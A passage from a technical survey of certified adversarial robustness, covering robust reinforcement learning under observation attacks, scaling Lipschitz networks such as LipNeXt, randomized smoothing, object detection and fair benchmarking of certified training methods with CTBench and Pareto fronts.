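Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defence" for their method because it cannot certify unseen data. For ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, they report reward under PGD attacks but no certification rates. On Fruitbot, RADIAL-PPO earned an average reward of 25.8 on the full range of levels under attack at 5/255, compared with 8.5 for ordinary PPO, and the two methods had the same clean reward. On the training levels of Coinrun and Jumper, RADIAL-PPO had a lower clean reward than ordinary PPO.

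### Stronger attacks on robust policies

For continuous control, the main evidence of robustness is reward under attack, which depends heavily on the attack used. Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on simulated walking robots with five attacks. Among these, the critic attack uses the value function from training. The MAD attack searches for the observation that changes the action most. The robust Sarsa attack learns a new value function for the finished policy and searches for observations that lead to low-value actions.

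The table gives average rewards, with radii measured on normalised states. In every row, the strongest attack was robust Sarsa, alone or combined with MAD.

| Robot and ℓ∞ radius | Training | Clean | Critic attack | MAD attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3,168 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO, SGLD | 3,523 | 3,666 | 2,997 | 1,403 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO, relaxation | 3,704 | 3,698 | 3,443 | 1,224 |
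| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO | 4,620 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | SA-PPO, SGLD | 4,912 | 5,019 | 4,756 | 2,468 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | SA-PPO, relaxation | 4,487 | 4,572 | 4,343 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | PPO | 5,271 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 884 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | SA-PPO, SGLD | 6,624 | 6,587 | 6,586 | 6,074 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | SA-PPO, relaxation | 6,401 | 6,398 | 6,380 | 4,690 |

The relaxation-trained Hopper policy lost almost no reward under the critic and MAD attacks, but lost two thirds of it under the strongest attack. SA-PPO still did better than PPO in every case, although its relaxation-trained version did worse than its SGLD version under the strongest attack on all three robots.

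Oikarinen and colleagues tested their continuous-control policies only with the MAD attack. On Hopper, with a perturbation size of 0.075, RADIAL-PPO kept a reward of 3,252, compared with 3,165 for SA-PPO. Given how much MAD underestimated SA-PPO's vulnerability, this is weak evidence of worst-case robustness.

Finding the strongest attack on a fixed policy is a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's actions are the observations it shows the agent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses this for training, alternating between improving the agent and a learned adversary. Liang and colleagues object that such methods double the computation and need extra experience from the environment. A policy can also adapt to one attacker. They observed that a walking robot trained this way, with a later and stronger adversary, learned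 to hop on one leg.

### Estimating the worst case during training

Liang and colleagues explain why stable actions may not be enough. If one of two routes home passes close to a bomb, a policy that takes that route can have very stable actions and still be destroyed by a tiny deviation. A safer policy would take the other route.

Their method, WocaR-RL, trains a second value network on the recursion for Q_worst, using convex relaxations to find the actions an adversary could make the policy take. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the possible next actions have worst-case values of 10 and 2, the training target is 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8. The policy then learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values as well as high ordinary values. WocaR-RL also penalises unstable actions, mainly in states where the choice of action matters most.

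Training does not require a separate attacker. On the Walker robot, Liang and colleagues report 20% more reward than the best earlier method under the strongest attack, with about half the training samples and running time. The value network learns from samples and may be wrong, so its output estimates the worst-case reward but is not a certified lower bound.

### Limiting the largest Bellman error

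*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) attributes fragile policies to how Q-learning measures error. The Bellman error is the difference between Q(s, a) and the value implied by the next step, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). Ordinary training minimises the average of its square. A network can have a very small average error and still rank actions wrongly in a few narrow regions of the state space, and an adversary can shift the observed state into one of these regions whenever the true state is close enough to it.

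The Bellman infinity-error is the largest Bellman error over all states and actions. If it is at most δ, every Q-value is within δ/(1 − γ) of its optimal value. The greedy action is then right in every state where the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than twice that amount. With γ = 0.99, however, a Bellman infinity-error of 0.01 only guarantees that Q-values are within 1 of optimal.

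The paper also proves that the best ordinary policy is the best robust policy under a consistency assumption, roughly that an allowed perturbation never changes which action is best. The three-state example violates this assumption, which is why robustness and reward conflict there. The training method, CAR-DQN, minimises a substitute for the infinity-error, so the theorem doesn't certify the trained network. CAR-DQN handles only discrete actions, but *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the analysis to methods that train a policy directly.

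### An application to radio jamming

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, apply similar methods to a simulated radio link that adjusts its frequency, power and modulation to avoid three jammers. Its sensor readings of each jammer's power can be off by up to 10 watts. One method, PGD-DDQN, trains on the worst observations that PGD finds. The other, NQC-DDQN, computes Q-value intervals with IBP, compresses them, and penalises overlaps with the best action's interval.

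The two methods reduced throughput by 3.11% and 2.38% relative to a network trained with perfect sensing. Within the 10-watt limit, about 83.3% of NQC-DDQN's actions matched those that network would take with perfect sensing. This rate hardly changed as the errors grew, so most of the disagreement probably came from differences between the policies rather than sensor noise.

Zhao and colleagues describe NQC-DDQN's decisions as invariant within the error limit, but they tested it with 200 runs of random errors, not with attacks, and report no certification rate. Their printed interval formula, which computes a layer's lower bound from the lower inputs and its upper bound from the upper inputs, is also valid only for nonnegative weights. For a weight of −1 and an input between 0 and 1, it gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of −1. If their code follows the formula, its intervals cannot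 be used to prove anything about the network's actions.

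## Scaling to large models and datasets

Of the two main families of certified networks, Lipschitz networks have scaled much further than networks trained with bound-based methods. Lipschitz networks have been scaled to the full ImageNet dataset and to two billion weights. The largest commonly used benchmark for bound-based training is ImageNet64 at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, where De Palma's distilled networks average 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy.

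### What limits bound-trained networks

Depth is one obstacle to scaling. Mao and colleagues found that the tightness of IBP boxes falls exponentially with depth at initialisation, and that IBP training stopped benefiting from extra layers after the seventh. This is probably one reason most of the field still uses CNN-7.

The other obstacle is the final verification. For ImageNet64, training takes roughly four days on one graphics card, and verification takes roughly 12 days. An ordinary 224 × 224 photograph has 12 times as many pixels as an ImageNet64 image, and branch-and-bound's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma tested his teacher networks with several training methods, but ran only one of them on ImageNet64 because of the computation required.

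Checking only part of the test set saves time but can give misleading results. The ImageNet64 network that De Palma compared with its teacher was certified on 5.6% of the first 500 test images, compared with an average of 14.12% on the whole set. On TinyImageNet, the first 500 images gave a higher figure than the whole set, 32.6% compared with an average of 27.61%.

### What limits Lipschitz networks

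A Lipschitz network needs no verifier, so the difficulties in scaling it lie in training. Most orthogonal layers compute their weights from free parameters at every training step and differentiate through that computation. Hu and colleagues describe numerical problems in the two strongest earlier ImageNet networks, LiResNet and BRONet. LiResNet estimates each block's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and penalises the product of these constants in the loss. This sometimes caused overflows in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that makes training faster, so they had to train LiResNet with 32-bit numbers. BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, applies its convolutions in the frequency domain, which requires complex numbers. Hu and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much memory and computation as 64-bit arithmetic.

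Boissin and colleagues showed with Orthogonium that computing orthogonal weights need not be slow. But larger networks had also brought little benefit. For example, on TinyImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters has a certified accuracy of 23.2%, while BRONet reaches 29.0% with 75 million.

### Training without leaving the orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, has no formula for turning free parameters into orthogonal weights. It stores an orthogonal matrix X, and each training step turns X into another orthogonal matrix:

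1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to X.
2. Keep only the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG, which is (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2. The rest would change the lengths of vectors.
3. Apply the momentum and scaling of Adam, a standard optimiser, and multiply by minus the learning rate. The result is a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A.
4. Replace X by X·exp(A).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new X is too. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the factor Xᵀ, but the formulas in the text include it. Without this factor, A would not generally be skew-symmetric.

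Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would take too long, but large networks need small learning rates, so A is small and a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 if the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05. It adds the A³ term for norms up to 0.25 and the A⁴ term for norms up to 1, and computes the full exponential for larger norms. This takes at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. SOC also truncates the series, but it exponentiates the whole weight matrix instead of a small update, so it needs more terms.

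In two dimensions, A = [[0, −θ], [θ, 0]] and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle θ. When A has a norm of 0.05, θ is about 0.035, and truncating the exponential series after A²/2 lengthens vectors by two parts in ten million. Truncating it after A would lengthen them by 0.06%, which would compound to a factor of almost 1.9 over 1,000 steps.

Small errors still accumulate, so at the end of each epoch LipNeXt computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

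A second stabiliser adapts Lookahead, a method that regularly averages the current weights with those from K steps earlier. Averaging two orthogonal matrices generally breaks orthogonality. For example, averaging the identity matrix with a 90-degree rotation gives a matrix that multiplies every vector's length by 0.71. LipNeXt instead returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the accumulated update, which in this example gives a 45-degree rotation. Removing the projection lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%, and removing Lookahead lowered it to 72.4%.

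LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which can round a number by up to 0.4%. Brau and colleagues caution that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline. Projecting the final weights and computing the certificates in higher precision should remove most of this error.

### Shifts instead of convolutions

This training procedure works on square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore applies its matrices to the channels of each pixel separately and uses shifts to move information between pixels. One block computes

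z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(x + p)) + b)

R and M are orthogonal, p is a learned offset for each position, b is a bias and σ is the activation. S shifts one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. R mixes the channels first, so different blocks shift different combinations of them. S has no weights, and it preserves length because it only rearranges values.

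LipNeXt uses shifts because, by the theorem in the section on orthogonal layers, they are the only single-channel convolutions that preserve length, up to a change of sign. The proof by Hu and colleagues has a gap. They show that the squares of the kernel's entries must sum to 1 and the entries themselves to 1 or −1, then conclude that only one entry is nonzero. But the entries 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 satisfy both conditions. On an image three pixels wide, a kernel with these entries in one row even preserves length.

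The theorem holds when the image is large enough compared with the kernel. A convolution that preserves length has a kernel that is perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a one-row kernel has several nonzero entries, the copy can be shifted until its first nonzero entry lies on the original's last. No other nonzero entries overlap, so the dot product is the product of two nonzero numbers and cannot be zero. The same argument works in two dimensions. It requires an image at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high for a k × k kernel, or five pixels for a 3 × 3 kernel.

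On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy was 53.6% with no shifts, 67.4% with every channel shifted, and 73.2% in the standard setting. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel erases the information about where features were. Without the offsets p, zero padding worked slightly better than wrap-around padding, probably because the zeros mark where the edges are. With the offsets, wrap-around padding worked better.

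The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Its slope is always 1 or −1, except where an input to the absolute value is zero. With β = 0.5 and suitable rotations before and after, it is identical to MaxMin, because

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

and the minimum has a minus sign before the last term. The default β = 0.75 certified 73.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.7% for MaxMin.

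### Results on ImageNet

The table gives percentages from Hu and colleagues, who trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two ℓ2 radii. LiResNet++ is a later version of LiResNet. Training times are in minutes per epoch on eight H100 graphics cards.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified, 36/255 | Clean / certified, 1 | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 | 5.3 |
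| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | not reported | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported | 10.5 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 | 17.8 |

LipNeXt's most impressive result is its training speed. Its billion-parameter model trains faster than BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. The gain in certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 is modest: 3.6 points over BRONet without generated images and 0.5 points over BRONet with them. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies 8.2 points more than LiResNet and has more than twice its clean accuracy, but the LiResNet model is about 40 times smaller.

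Clean accuracy is still far below the roughly 84% of an undefended vision transformer. The radii are also small for images of this size. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, changes each colour value by about two thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale.

### Width, depth and overfitting

To test how certified accuracy changes with network size, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for a radius of 1. With 32 blocks, certified accuracy was 22.9% at a width of 1,024 channels, 26.2% at 2,048 and 30.0% at 4,096. At a width of 2,048, it rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.2% with 32, but was only 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. Among networks with a billion parameters, the one with 32 blocks and a width of 4,096 did best.

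An inconsistency in the reported results weakens the evidence that depth stops helping. The network with 128 blocks of width 2,048 has a certified accuracy of 26.8% in one comparison and 28.9% in the comparison at a billion parameters. If the higher figure is right, extra depth was still helping. With either figure, the results show no sign that width stops helping.

Small datasets limit how much larger networks help. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues report that even larger networks continued to gain clean accuracy and lose certified accuracy. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. On TinyImageNet, the same increase in size improved certified accuracy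 at every radius.

### Generated training images

Images from a diffusion model can supply the missing data. The table shows their effect on LipNeXt, in percent.

| Training of LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters, real images only | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |
| 256 million parameters, with generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 | 62.1 | 51.2 | 27.5 |
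| 512 million parameters, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |

With the extra images, the larger network is better in every column, and certified accuracy at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 rises by more than 11 points.

Generated images also help networks other than LipNeXt. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) found that adding one to ten million of them improved all four kinds of network it tested. SortNet gained 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, reaching 41.8%. The images seem to act partly as a regulariser. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered SortNet's certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4% when it was trained on real images alone, but raised it slightly when generated images were included.

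In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu and colleagues argue that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, not because they are of better quality. Some real images are so hard that training on them does not improve robustness, and adding easy ones helps the network learn a robust boundary. Training on generated images alone led to overfitting and worse results.

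Brau and colleagues, citing Altstidl and colleagues (2024) among others, write that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, by up to eight points in some cases. They also report Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. By that rule, four million images, or more than six doublings of the original 50,000, would add about 30 points. Lai and colleagues' generated images added only about eight points to BRONet at 36/255. A generated image therefore seems to help much less than a new photograph, unless the rule fails for such large increases.

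### Randomized smoothing at the same scale

Randomized smoothing worked on ImageNet long before Lipschitz networks did, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. If p(x) is the probability that the classifier chooses a given class when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is a 1/σ-Lipschitz function of x. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is therefore a Lipschitz method whose constant comes from the noise instead of the architecture. Newer versions use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. On MNIST, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that this preserved certified accuracy much better at large radii than smoothing without a denoiser.

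Hu and colleagues evaluated LipNeXt at a radius of 1 because smoothing papers commonly use that radius, but they compared LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks. Their 22.4% result therefore does not show whether Lipschitz networks or smoothing can certify more images at that radius.

A smoothing certificate is probabilistic and can be false. Hu and colleagues say that the failure rate is typically below 0.1% and argue that even this is unacceptable in security-critical uses. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a rate of 0.1% would mean at most about 50 false certificates. A deterministic certificate has no such error rate in theory, but the faults that Tobler and colleagues found in GloRo's code could produce far more false certificates.

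The difference in computation is clearer. LipNeXt classifies and certifies an image in one pass, while smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands, so most smoothing results come from at most 1,000 images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each to compute the radius. At radius zero, its advantage over an earlier method was two percentage points, or five images. With a sample of this size, a certified accuracy near 50% has an uncertainty of about six points in either direction.

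### Attention

Nearly all of today's largest models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens (pieces of text or blocks of an image). With the tokens as the rows of x, an attention layer computes

softmax( x W_Q W_Kᵀ xᵀ / √d ) · x W_V

The softmax turns products between tokens into weights, and the layer then takes weighted averages of the tokens. A change in the input can therefore change both the weights and the values they multiply.

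A small example shows why no Lipschitz constant exists. Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, a and −a, and set all the weight matrices to 1. The output for the first token is the equal average of all three, which is 0. If the first token rises slightly, its product with a becomes positive and its product with −a becomes negative, so weight moves from −a to a. The output then changes at a rate of (2a² + 1)/3, which grows without limit as a increases. The rate is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. Three tokens are enough to show this, although Luo and colleagues give unbounded sequence length as the reason in one passage. If the inputs are bounded, a finite constant exists, but it can be very large.

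The first substitute, L2 attention, replaces the product of two tokens with the negative of their squared distance. In the example, the distant tokens a and −a then receive almost no weight. The rate of change is 1.4 for a = 1 and 1.0 for a = 10. Luo and colleagues explain that the bound for L2 attention does not depend on the size of the input, but still grows with the number of tokens.

LipsFormer (2023) replaces every part of the transformer that lacks a useful Lipschitz bound. It uses a scaled cosine similarity between tokens, and shrinks each layer's contribution before adding it to the layer's input. It also changes layer normalisation, which usually divides by a token's standard deviation and so becomes arbitrarily sensitive as that deviation approaches zero. The resulting model has a provably finite Lipschitz constant, but the design has mainly been used to make training more stable.

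*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites two more recent attempts at certifiable transformers, the shift-based LipShiFT and a 1-Lipschitz form of self-attention. But as of October 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified by Lipschitz bounds at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt avoids the problem by replacing attention with shifts. Smoothing and the masking defences against patches can certify transformers because they do not need to bound the network itself.

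### Object detection

An object detector has to find an unknown number of objects in an image, draw a box around each and label it. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent et al., 2026) applies Lipschitz constraints to SSD, a standard detector. It replaces SSD's convolutions with orthogonal ones and its ReLUs with GroupSort, but leaves the part that predicts the boxes unconstrained, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can handle regression. A variant, SLipSSD, rescales the layers, which raises both clean accuracy and the Lipschitz constant.

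Neither detector has a certificate. A proof would have to cover the unconstrained boxes, the step that discards overlapping detections, and the rule for matching boxes to objects. Lébé and colleagues instead tested the detectors with up to six ℓ2 attacks per dataset. The table gives mean average precision in percent, a standard score that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The score under attack is each detector's lowest across the attacks.

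| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | SSD, clean / attacked | SLipSSD, clean / attacked | LipSSD, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (20 kinds of object), 3 | 78.7 / 0.0 | 65.1 / 7.0 | 56.6 / 16.6 |
| KITTI (road scenes), 1 | 79.8 / 20.9 | 80.0 / 53.8 | 76.8 / 65.3 |
| LARD (runways seen from aircraft), 1 | 95.1 / 1.6 | 95.4 / 15.4 | 94.8 / 20.3 |

LipSSD's constraints improve robustness on road scenes and runways with little or no loss of clean accuracy. On the more varied Pascal VOC images, LipSSD loses 22 points, perhaps partly because its orthogonal layers cannot start from pretrained weights. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD, but detection is no slower.

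Adversarial training and Lipschitz constraints can also work together. On Pascal VOC at a radius of 5, adversarially trained SLipSSD did slightly worse than adversarially trained SSD against the two attacks used in training, but up to 15 points better against the four others. Like all results under attack, these scores are upper estimates of robustness.

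## The trade-off with clean accuracy and fair comparison of methods

Every certified training method has at least one setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy. This setting is the weight κ of the clean loss in IBP training, the size τ of the small box in SABR, and the weight α of the interval bounds in MTL-IBP. For Lipschitz networks, the settings are the margin offset and temperature of the loss, and for randomized smoothing, it is the amount of noise. Training for a larger radius than the one to be certified also shifts the balance, usually towards certified accuracy.

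The same training method can produce very different balances of clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues used plain IBP to train one network with 62.2% clean and 28.3% certified accuracy, and another with 51.0% and 35.4%. If a paper reports only one such network, readers can't tell whether a new method is better or just uses a different setting.

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one of them. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front, and comparing methods fairly requires each method's whole front.

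### Equal conditions in CTBench

Older comparisons were also flawed because researchers usually copied the figures for rival methods from earlier papers, which had used different training schedules, verifiers and time limits. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reran six certified training methods in one code library. All six used CNN-7 with batch normalisation, the same training schedule on any given dataset, and the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

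They also corrected two errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Some code computed the averages over only part of a batch. Other code changed the averages within a single training step, so it computed the attack and the clean loss on slightly different networks.

They tuned each method for certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. They searched over the ℓ1 penalty, the weight of the clean loss, sometimes the training radius, and the method's own settings. The table shows the lead of the best newer method (SABR, TAPS, STAPS or MTL-IBP) over plain IBP, in percentage points of certified accuracy.

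| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Lead in the original papers | Lead in CTBench |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

At large radii, the lead over IBP in certified accuracy almost disappeared. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP averaged 35.0% certified accuracy over three random seeds and MTL-IBP averaged 35.2%, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was still about five points higher. At small radii on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, most of the lead in certified accuracy remained.

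Some of the improvements over the original papers only trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 63.2% to 64.4%, but its clean accuracy fell from 80.1% to 78.8%. CROWN-IBP gained three points of certified accuracy and lost four of clean accuracy. Plain IBP improved on both measures, with clean accuracy rising from 66.8% to 67.5% and certified accuracy from 52.9% to 56.0%.

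The choice of verifier matters as much as the tuning. The table gives the certified accuracy of the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 under three verifiers, from weakest to strongest.

| Training | Interval bounds (%) | CROWN-IBP bounds (%) | MN-BaB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2 | 54.6 | 56.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.9 | 54.9 | 57.1 |
| SABR | 12.1 | 44.8 | 63.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6 | 23.3 | 64.4 |

The ranking reverses completely between the first column and the last. But two strong branch-and-bound verifiers, MN-BaB and OVAL, disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at this radius.

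### What the trained networks have in common

Mao and colleagues also found that the six methods tend to fail on the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none of the six networks was certified on 2,350 test images, and all six were certified on 4,311. If their failures were independent, we would expect 35 and 507. Some images therefore seem to be hard for all these methods, and Mao and colleagues suggest training on easy images first. But the six networks also share an architecture, training data and the use of interval bounds, so the images may not be the only cause of the shared failures.

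Running 50 noisy copies of each image through the network and counting the ReLUs that change state gives a lower bound on the number of unstable neurons, and interval bounds give an upper bound. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the true share of unstable neurons is between 1.5% and 3.4%. Certified training left fewer unstable neurons than adversarial training did.

Switching neurons off is less harmful than earlier work had assumed. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP did but were more accurate. At 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP did. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, no certified method did.

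The networks were also more robust than ordinary ones to many kinds of image corruption not used in training, such as blur, noise and pixelation. They were less robust to changes in the brightness or contrast of the whole image. A plausible reason is that such a change alters every pixel and takes the image far outside the perturbation ball used in training.

### Comparing whole fronts

CTBench still reports one network per method and setting. Kaulen and colleagues searched for whole fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. Their procedure has three steps:

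1. Train a network with some choice of learning rate, schedule, penalties, training radius and method-specific settings, and measure its clean accuracy and the share of images that fast incomplete verifiers can certify.
2. Fit a statistical model to all results so far and use it to pick the settings most likely to extend the front. Repeat for 100 trials, and run the whole search three times, for 300 trials per method and benchmark.
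3. Check the networks on the resulting front, or one from each group of near-identical ones, with the complete verifier αβ-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The table gives the two ends of each front as clean / certified accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark and method | Highest clean accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: IBP | 75.3 / 54.3 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
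| CIFAR-10, 2/255: CROWN-IBP | 79.5 / 54.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: SABR | 83.1 / 60.0 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: MTL-IBP | 81.5 / 62.8 | 79.1 / 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: IBP | 62.2 / 28.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: CROWN-IBP | 61.4 / 28.7 | 49.7 / 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: SABR | 59.1 / 28.7 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: MTL-IBP | 58.8 / 32.6 | 51.9 / 35.7 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255: IBP | 34.2 / 20.8 | 31.9 / 21.8 |
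| TinyImageNet, 1/255: CROWN-IBP | 32.4 / 20.7 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255: SABR | 42.3 / 23.1 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255: MTL-IBP | 39.8 / 30.5 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At the two small radii, SABR leads at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP leads at high certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's lead on CIFAR-10 is only 0.1 points, below the 0.5 points that Kaulen and colleagues require to call a difference significant. On TinyImageNet, its lead is almost two points, and its certified accuracy of 30.7% is also higher than AD-CERT's 28.2%. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and IBP and CROWN-IBP lead at high clean accuracy.

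Good tuning can improve results as much as a new method. SABR dates from 2022, and one SABR-trained network on the Pareto front for perturbation radius 2/255 has 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy. CC-Dist, the distillation method from 2026, averages about the same, with 81.6% and 64.4%. The comparison somewhat favors SABR, because SABR's result is the best of many trials, while CC-Dist's is an average over six runs.

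CROWN-IBP improved most on CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues write that it gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy at 2/255 over the best earlier result, but their table shows gains of 5.3 points in clean accuracy and 5.9 in certified accuracy over the 2020 original. Two choices seem to explain much of the gain. The search kept a large weight on the clean loss to the end of training, which recent work had dropped. It also kept the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds to the end at 2/255, but switched almost entirely to interval bounds at 8/255. The switch agrees with the evidence that tighter relaxations help at small radii and hurt at large ones.

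The fast verifiers in step 1 are a weakness of the search. At 8/255, they ranked the networks on each front in almost the same order as the complete verifier, but for MTL-IBP at 2/255 the rank correlation was only 0.33 (1 means the same order). The search may therefore have missed lightly regularised networks that only branch-and-bound can certify, and the true fronts could be better than the published ones.

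### Tuning on the test set

Choosing settings on the test images, as most of the field does, inflates the results. Suppose 300 trials are equally good and their measured accuracies differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best trial will look almost 0.9 points better than it is. Real trials differ in quality, which reduces the bias but never eliminates it.

Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test set in their main results, so that others could compare them with earlier papers, but they call this practice clearly problematic. They repeated the CIFAR-10 search with 20% of the training images held out for validation, and used the test set only at the end. The fronts tuned on the test set dominated the new ones completely at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified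 networks generalise.

The size of the bias is less clear than its direction. Holding out 20% leaves 40,000 images for training, and the paper mentions no retraining on all 50,000. By the rule that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy, training on 10,000 fewer images could by itself lower certified accuracy by about 1.6 points.

Chance also affects the result of a single run. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their Pareto fronts with three seeds, some networks no longer belonged on the fronts. Averaging several runs for every trial would help, but would multiply the computation needed.

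Researchers now have tools for cleaner comparisons. RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN*, the code library behind the study, includes the search procedure and an example that tunes on a validation split before measuring test accuracy. *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) provides 145 networks from the verified fronts, so later work can compare against them without repeating the search.

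### The cost of verification

Verifying the MTL-IBP front on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours, compared with 237 hours for the search itself. Lowering the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut verification to 208 hours and left the front nearly unchanged. For SABR, the same change cut verification from 1,585 to 227 hours. These times are six to seven times shorter, although the paper reports a factor of more than ten. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

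Kaulen and colleagues argue from this that the field should aim for networks that take little compute to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. Otherwise, they say, only groups with large computing clusters can take part. Their evidence supports comparing methods with a shorter time limit but not with a much weaker verifier, since interval bounds alone would have ranked MTL-IBP last in CTBench.

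### Results that cannot share a ranking

LipNeXt certifies 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and MTL-IBP certifies 64.6% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. These figures don't show that LipNeXt is more robust, because neither ball contains the other. Converting each certificate to the other norm doesn't make them comparable, because LipNeXt's then covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255 and MTL-IBP's an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255.

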